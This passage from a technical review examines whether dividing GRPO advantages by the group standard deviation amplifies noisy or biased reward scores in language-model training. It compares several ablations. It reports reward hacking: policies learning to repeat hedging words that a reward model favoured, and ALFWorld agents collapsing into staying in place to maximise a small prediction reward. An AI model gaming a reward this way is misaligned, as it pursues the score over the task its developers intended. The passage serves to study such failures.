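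t² × [(1 − 1/G)² + (G − 1)/G²] = t² × (1 − 1/G)

If the errors are also normally distributed, the advantage has the wrong sign with probability

Φ( −|d| / (t√(1 − 1/G)) )

Zheng and colleagues point out that it is optimistic to evaluate this formula one standard deviation from the group's mean, as in the earlier example of prompts A and B, because most responses lie closer to the mean, where noise can more easily reverse the sign of their advantage.

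An average over all responses is easy to calculate if true quality is normally distributed too. Write σ for the standard deviation of true quality. The true and observed differences from the group mean then have a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability, and the average chance of a wrong sign is

arctan(t/σ) / π

where the angle is in radians. The group size cancels out. The table uses groups of eight for the third column.

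| σ / t | Reliability | Wrong sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Wrong sign, average over responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 2% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 39% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 46% | 47% |

When reliability is high, most of the advantages with the wrong sign belong to responses near the group mean. These advantages are small, so the mistakes matter less than they would on larger ones. At a reliability of 20%, as on the nearly tied prompt B, even clearly better responses often get a negative advantage.

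Scoring the same responses repeatedly gives a rough idea of where real rewards fall in this table. Weng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 100 instruction-following prompts and scored each response ten times with a language model judge. The sign of a response's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding code that checks explicit requirements, such as length, reduced this to 11.8%.

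If these are the rates for two separate scorings and the scores are normally distributed, the share of within-group variance that repeats from one scoring to the next is cos(0.186π), or 83%. With the code checks, the share is 93%. It includes any error the judge makes consistently, so true reliability is probably lower. The researchers also chose prompts on which some responses met more requirements than others, so signs would probably flip more often in nearly tied groups.

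For the travel plans, counting consistent errors raises the estimated rate of wrong signs. Suppose the true quality of eight-traveller plans in one group has a standard deviation of one point. With the variance from rescoring the same text, 0.42, the formula gives a wrong-sign rate of 18%. With the variance between versions of the same plan, 1.10, which includes consistent errors, the rate is 26%.

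Zheng and colleagues call the assumption of independent normal errors a best case, partly because errors on the same prompt may be correlated. Correlation is harmless if the error is the same for the whole group, but errors that depend on features only some responses share are more dangerous.

On the earlier prompt C, a favoured style raised half the centred scores by 0.05 and lowered the other half by 0.05, on top of random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the responses also differ in quality. A response whose true quality is 0.05 above average then gets the wrong sign 14% of the time if it uses the style and 50% of the time if it does not. The average is 32%, hardly more than the 30% that random error alone would cause, but the mistakes now mostly favour the same style, so they add up across prompts.

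### How the spread changes during training

Training can turn a prompt whose responses have widely different scores into one whose responses nearly tie. Suppose each update changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, as it would if every response had its own parameter. If the advantage is the score minus the mean, with no division by the standard deviation, the average score then rises at a rate proportional to s², the variance of the policy's scores. The average cannot exceed the highest score available for the prompt, so s must eventually shrink toward zero.

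Under per-group scaling, the average rises in proportion to s instead of s². When s is 0.1, it rises ten times as fast at the same learning rate. The remaining spread therefore also disappears sooner.

The standard deviation, s, can grow before it shrinks. If 5% of the responses to a prompt score one point above the rest, s is 0.22. It rises to 0.5 when half do and returns to 0.22 when 95% do. A KL penalty may also stop the policy from changing before s becomes small.

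Whether reliability falls depends on whether the errors shrink too. If the policy learns to avoid poor responses but still varies its style, true differences shrink while style-related errors remain. A prompt like A could then become like B, with σ/t falling from 10 to 0.5 and the average chance of a wrong sign rising from 3% to 35%. Per-group scaling would keep the advantages at full size throughout.

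If the policy instead converges on nearly identical texts, the errors may shrink along with the true differences. But similar content does not guarantee similar errors, since the judges in the travel experiment often differed by about a point on versions of the same plan.

The evidence from training runs is less direct. Weng and colleagues write that responses to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training continues, which makes a judge's overall score less useful for telling them apart. They therefore reduce the weight of that score from 1 to 0 over 800 steps and rely increasingly on detailed criteria and code checks. They don't present their claim as a measurement of the spread.

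An experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues illustrates what training can reinforce once a policy has settled on an answer. They trained a reward model on preference pairs. In 80% of the pairs, only one response followed the instructions. In the other 20%, both responses did the task equally well, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

A policy trained on these scores with GRPO answered a riddle with "casino" at step 32. It gave the same answer at step 112, but by then it was repeating "possibly" in sentence after sentence. Across the test prompts, it got better at following instructions and then got worse. The researchers conclude that score differences between equally good responses can be a signal the policy learns to exploit, not just noise that averages out. Since the policy trained with GRPO throughout, the experiment does not separate the effect of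 dividing by the standard deviation from the effect of the reward model's preference.

A developer can detect such a change by scoring reworded copies of each response for a sample of prompts. If the scores of one response's copies differ about as much as the scores of different responses to the same prompt, most of the remaining spread probably reflects wording.

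## What training comparisons show when scores are dense and noisy

If scoring error makes the division harmful, models trained on reward model scores should perform better without it. Most comparisons so far used verifiable rewards or changed other things along with the division. A few experiments come closer to testing this because they use graded scores and change little besides the division.

### An ablation with a reward model

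Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test while developing DARLING. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model, scored them.

The DARLING paper compares training with and without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, under three rewards. The first is the quality score alone. The second multiplies that score by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The third, DARLING's own reward, multiplies the quality score by the share of the other responses that a classifier labels as different in meaning.

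GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.0 and for length and formatting on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The ranges are the reported intervals.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
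| Quality | 48.74 | 52.57 | 61.1 (57.6–65.6) | 68.1 (64.6–70.8) |
| Quality × new wording | 48.48 | 53.82 | 65.3 (62.0–68.9) | 71.9 (68.6–75.5) |
| Quality × new meaning (DARLING) | 51.64 | 55.15 | 69.7 (66.4–73.7) | 68.8 (65.5–71.7) |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, which used DARLING's own reward and was evaluated on Arena-Hard, the win rate fell by 0.9 points. If the ranges are independent 95% intervals, a difference between two models has to be about 5 or 6 points to exceed the uncertainty in the evaluation. The gains of 7.0 and 6.6 points are slightly above that threshold, and the fall of 0.9 is far below it.

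The intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The paper's main results come from one model per method, and the ablation doesn't appear to repeat runs either, so the table probably comes from six runs in total. The paper doesn't include this ablation for the larger 70-billion-parameter model.

The model still learned with the division in place. The untrained model won 31.9% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 7.1% of those on Arena-Hard, so most of the improvement happened with or without the division. But the division accounts for most of DARLING's lead over GRPO. Dropping it from plain GRPO closes 3.8 points of the 6.4-point gap on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points of the 7.7-point gap on Arena-Hard.

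The row for quality alone is the best evidence about the division itself, because in the other two rows the division also interferes with the novelty bonus. If every response in a group has a novelty of 0.5, multiplying by it halves all the scores, and dividing by their standard deviation undoes the halving. Without the division, that group counts half as much as a group with the same quality scores and a novelty of 1. This may be why removing the division raised the number of distinct responses per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49 under DARLING's reward, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 when training rewarded quality alone.

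One earlier result conflicts with DARLING's. In the REINFORCE++ test with a Bradley-Terry reward model, GRPO scored 2.2 points higher on Arena-Hard than RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. That comparison changed more than the scale, so DARLING's ablation deserves more weight, but it is still unclear how general the gain is.

### Is noise the reason?

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to scoring error that the division amplifies, but they did not measure the error in Athene's scores or how much those scores varied within groups.

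As support, they cite results on math problems with 0/1 rewards from a deterministic checker, where the division made almost no difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Average accuracy on a single attempt was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4% either way.

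This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two experiments differ in more than scoring error. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the division changes the relative weights of mixed groups by at most a factor of about 1.5, so it can do little to help or harm, even if the checker makes mistakes. The mathematics runs also used a different base model from the reward model runs and, unlike them, had no KL penalty.

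Another explanation is that removing the division would suit the benchmarks better even if every score were exact. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge prefers the model's response. If the scores are calibrated log odds, subtracting only the group mean weights all but the largest score gaps roughly by their effect on this win rate.

In the forecasting runs of Ye and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation made stated probabilities worse but did not reduce accuracy. These runs also involve a distorted objective rather than error in the scoring.

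### Step size and the KL penalty

Removing the division also changes the size of the advantages. If every group had the same standard deviation s, the centred scores would be s times as large as the standardised ones. A model might improve simply because its updates became larger or smaller.

The Adam optimiser removes most of this effect. For each parameter θ, Adam keeps a running average m̂ of the gradient and a running average v̂ of its square. Its step is

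change in θ = η × m̂ / (√v̂ + κ)

where η is the learning rate and κ is a tiny constant. Multiplying every gradient by 6 makes m̂ six times as large and v̂ 36 times as large. The square root of v̂ is then also six times as large, so the step stays the same, apart from the effect of κ.

Adam cannot cancel a change in the relative weights of groups, because it sees only their combined gradient. Take the earlier prompts A and B, whose scores have standard deviations of 1.005 and 0.112. Suppose that, for one parameter, an advantage of typical size 1 on A would produce a gradient of +1, and the same advantage on B would produce −2. Without the division, the combined gradient is

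1.005 × 1 − 0.112 × 2 = +0.78

With the division, it is 1 − 2 = −1, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction. Changing the learning rate cannot turn one update into the other.

The cancellation also takes time. Weng and colleagues used Adam settings under which m̂ reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v̂ the last 50. If the spread of scores shrinks slowly over a run, Adam adjusts and the steps stay about the same size, but a sudden change from one batch to the next still affects the step size.

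Adam does not protect the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Write g for the gradient from the advantages and h for the gradient of the penalty. If removing the division multiplies g by s, the total becomes

s × g − β × h = s × (g − (β/s) × h)

Adam cancels the s in front of the bracket, which leaves a penalty of strength β/s instead of β. Removing the division therefore halves the effective penalty if the reward model's groups typically have a standard deviation of 2, and makes it ten times as strong if they typically have a standard deviation of 0.1.

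In DARLING's runs with the reward model, the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.001 both with and without the division. The paper does not report the typical spread of Athene's scores, so it is unclear whether removing the division weakened or strengthened the penalty relative to the reward. It also does not report how far each model moved from the original. A penalty this weak may have had little effect either way, but a comparison at equal KL divergence would have settled the question.

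Gradient clipping can prevent Adam from completely cancelling a constant factor. Before Adam takes its step, many training programs shrink the whole gradient if its length exceeds a threshold, often 1. This is different from the clipping of probability ratios in the GRPO objective. Gradient clipping preserves the direction of the batch's gradient, and so the relative weights of the groups in it, but it changes how much one batch counts relative to the next. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 0.2 and 0.8. Neither reaches the threshold, and the second has four times the influence of the first on Adam's average. If a constant factor of 6 raises the lengths to 1.2 and 4.8, clipping reduces both to 1, and the batches count equally.

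### Replacing the division with a fixed factor

One way to reduce these confounds is to remove the division and multiply the centred scores by a constant that restores their usual size. Weng and colleagues did this with

A_i = 6 × (r_i − m)

Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they chose the factor of 6 to keep the advantages about as large as with the division. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by 0.167 in every group, so a group with that standard deviation gets the same advantages under both methods. With the fixed factor, three responses scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 get advantages of −3, 0 and +3, while three scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 get −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Per-group scaling gives both groups −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

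They compared the two methods by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with each, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and keeping all other settings equal. The methods performed alike at first, but the version with the fixed factor later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a benchmark for following explicit instructions.

This result makes it less likely that removing the division helps only by changing the overall size of the updates. If the factor was well chosen, it also kept the balance with the KL penalty about the same. But Weng and colleagues show only smoothed curves, without final scores or repeated runs, and they describe the experiment as a diagnostic. Their main experiments used a different judge.

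The fixed factor can match the size of the standardised advantages only while the typical standard deviation stays near 0.167, and the paper does not report how the standard deviation changed during training. If it fell to 0.08 as responses became more alike, the fixed-factor advantages would be about half as large as the standardised ones, and the KL penalty would count about twice as much relative to the reward. The curves separated late in training, when such a shift is most likely. Any such shift may have had little effect, however, because β was again 0.001.

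The evidence of noise is better here than in DARLING's ablation, because Weng and colleagues rescored fixed responses and found that advantages often changed sign. However, they rescored responses to a separate set of prompts, and they did not compare training runs whose rewards had different amounts of error. Their comparison therefore shows a benefit on a kind of score known to be noisy, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from the noise.

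### Recommendations scored by different people

Li, Jiang and colleagues measured noise and also varied it. Their models answer Reddit requests with a list of 20 films, books or musical artists. Usually several people have replied to each request, and they rarely name the same titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards a title if that person named it. It samples eight lists per request and computes advantages separately for each position in the list.

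For a small model about to start reinforcement learning on film requests, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. If we treat that choice as scoring error, reliability is about 15%, which is lower than on the nearly tied prompt B. This error is random, and averaging over everyone who replied removes it.

The next table compares per-group scaling with batch-level scaling for Qwen3.5-2B. Each score is the percentage of the titles people named that also appear in the model's list. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 15.40%.

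| Who determines the reward | How training samples requests | Per-group scaling | Batch-level scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | In proportion to replies | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| One person | Equally | 21.13 | 20.93 |
| Average over everyone | Equally | 22.53 | 21.95 |
| Anyone who named the title | Equally | 22.53 | 21.84 |

This comparison controls the size of the updates better than removing the division would, because batch-level scaling also standardises the advantages. Per-group scaling did slightly better in every row, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. In the one-person results, this lead did not consistently shrink as noise increased.

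The same pattern appears with one-person rewards across ten combinations of model and dataset. Per-group scaling did better in six and worse in four, with an average lead of about 0.2 points. So the division did no visible harm even when most of the variance was noise, probably because these rewards are 0 or 1, which limits how much the division can enlarge the advantages in a group with little spread.

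Averaging over everyone produces graded rewards without that limit. When Li, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on average rewards with per-group scaling and no control on list length, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With length control, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally under the same reward and scaling, and it did as well as with a 0/1 reward that gave 1 to any title at least one person had named.

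The two set-ups differ in both the model and the length control, so it is unclear which of these prevented the failure. Li, Jiang and colleagues also saw instabilities in long runs of both their own method and Rank-GRPO. The divergence suggests that per-group scaling can fail on graded rewards, but the successful run shows that it doesn't always fail.

One experiment tested the effect of noise directly by averaging the reward over one, two, four or all of the people who had replied. With batch-level scaling, the model's results on validation requests rose by 1.4 points from the noisiest reward to the least noisy. The trend was almost the same with one fixed scale for all the runs, so a difference in step size is unlikely to explain it. With per-group scaling, the results did not rise as the noise fell.

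One would expect that last result if the division turned the remaining small differences back into large advantages. But it fits poorly with the table, where averaging over everyone raised the score from 21.13 to 22.53 under per-group scaling, also a gain of 1.4 points. The table uses test requests and the other experiment uses validation requests, but that difference may not explain the whole discrepancy.

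Another of their experiments reduced noise while keeping the division by group. They computed standardised advantages separately for each person who had replied, then averaged the advantages instead of the rewards. This improved Rank-GRPO by 0.93 points over three runs, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.04. Noise therefore hurts performance under per-group scaling. Attributing that harm to the division would require evidence that noise does less damage without it, and the gain of 1.4 points under batch-level scaling doesn't provide any.

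With a higher learning rate, Rank-GRPO learned faster at first but ended lower. This test concerned the benefit of pooling people's answers, so it does not show whether retuning the learning rate would change the comparison between scales.

### A small reward without scoring error

The most striking result comes from rewards with almost no scoring error. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing. In some runs, it also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location. A program checked each prediction against the actual observation, and the agent received an additional reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step.

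These extra rewards total at most 0.1 per attempt, 1% of the reward for success, but they supplied most of the variation in groups where all four attempts failed. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rate in percent. The first column of results averages the last six checks during training, and the second comes from a final test on 140 tasks.

| Extra reward | Division | Late in training | Final test |
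|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| None | No | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| For predictions | Yes | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| For predictions | No | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Random values of similar spread | Yes | 23.4 | not reported |

With the prediction reward, removing the division by the standard deviation raised success late in training from 1.0% to 51.6%. Without that reward, removing the division changed success by only about three percentage points. Oversized updates alone cannot explain the collapse, because the run with the division but no prediction reward learned normally at the same learning rate and KL coefficient.

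Most of these figures come from single runs. Three runs that divided by the standard deviation and did not use the extra reward ranged from 39.1% to 51.6% late in training, so differences of a few points mean little. The collapse is far larger than this variation. It also happened in a second run, in models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and with groups of 8 and 16.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* also varied the size of the prediction reward. With multipliers of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the largest advantages in failed groups were between about 7 and 9, and every run collapsed. Making the prediction reward smaller did not help as long as it supplied most of the variation in a group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the change.

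The 4-billion-parameter model improved for about the first 25 steps, then declined, and from step 85 it completed no tasks. By then, its predictions were always right, possibly because an agent that stays in one place can easily predict what it will see next. In a replay, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time.

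Turning off the division later did not restore performance in a second run. Training resumed without it 70 steps after the success rate first reached zero, and the agent failed every check over the next 50 steps.

Training with the division reached a success rate of 39.6% when it left out the groups in which every attempt failed, so those groups caused most of the harm. REINFORCE++, which divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch, reached 48.4% with the prediction reward and 55.2% without it. It also standardises the advantages, yet it avoided the collapse. This suggests that the collapse came from the relative weights of the groups rather than the overall size of the updates.

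The random values in the last row are the closest match to scoring error in this experiment. They replaced the prediction score, varied by about as much from step to step, and gave the agent nothing to exploit. Success fell to 23.4%, less than half the rate without an extra reward, but the agent did not collapse. This result fits the earlier point that a little error gives full weight to groups that would otherwise tie. Without the division, the random values would probably have done much less harm, because they were tiny compared with the reward of 10 for success, but the researchers did not test this.

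The collapse required a reward that the agent could learn to exploit. A policy can also exploit a reward model that gives slightly higher scores to a particular style. The comparison is limited because ALFWorld agents fail far more often than chat models give useless answers, and because standardising over individual steps allowed larger advantages than ordinary GRPO does.

The result also appeared in WebShop, where agents shop in a simulated online store and receive a graded score for how well their purchase matches a request. Success was 60.4% with the division and no prediction reward. Adding the prediction reward reduced it to 1.0%, and then removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Graded task scores therefore did not prevent this drop when the prediction reward accounted for most of the variation within groups.

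### A test that would separate the explanations

The next table lists which of these experiments measured scoring error, changed its amount during training, or controlled the size of the updates.

| Experiment | Measured the error | Varied the error | Controlled update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Weng and colleagues | Yes, on separate prompts | No | Roughly, with a fixed factor |
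| Li, Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparing two kinds of scaling |
| *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* | Predictions checked by rule | One run with random values | Partly, through the REINFORCE++ runs |

No experiment in the table varies the error of a learned reward model while training with and without the division. Researchers could do this by adapting the method of Razin and colleagues, who treated a strong reward model as the true measure of quality. They would add random error of several known sizes to that model's scores, then train with and without the division at each size. If noise explains DARLING's result, the benefit of removing the division should grow with the added error. If the benefit is just as large with no added error, a better match between the objective and the benchmark would be the more likely explanation.

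Such a test would need to tune the learning rate and KL coefficient separately for each method and compare models that had moved equally far from the original. It would also need several runs per setting, since a four-point gain on AlpacaEval could be partly luck. Adding a small bonus for a particular style instead of random error would show whether dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward model's consistent preferences more harmful than its random mistakes, as the ALFWorld results suggest.
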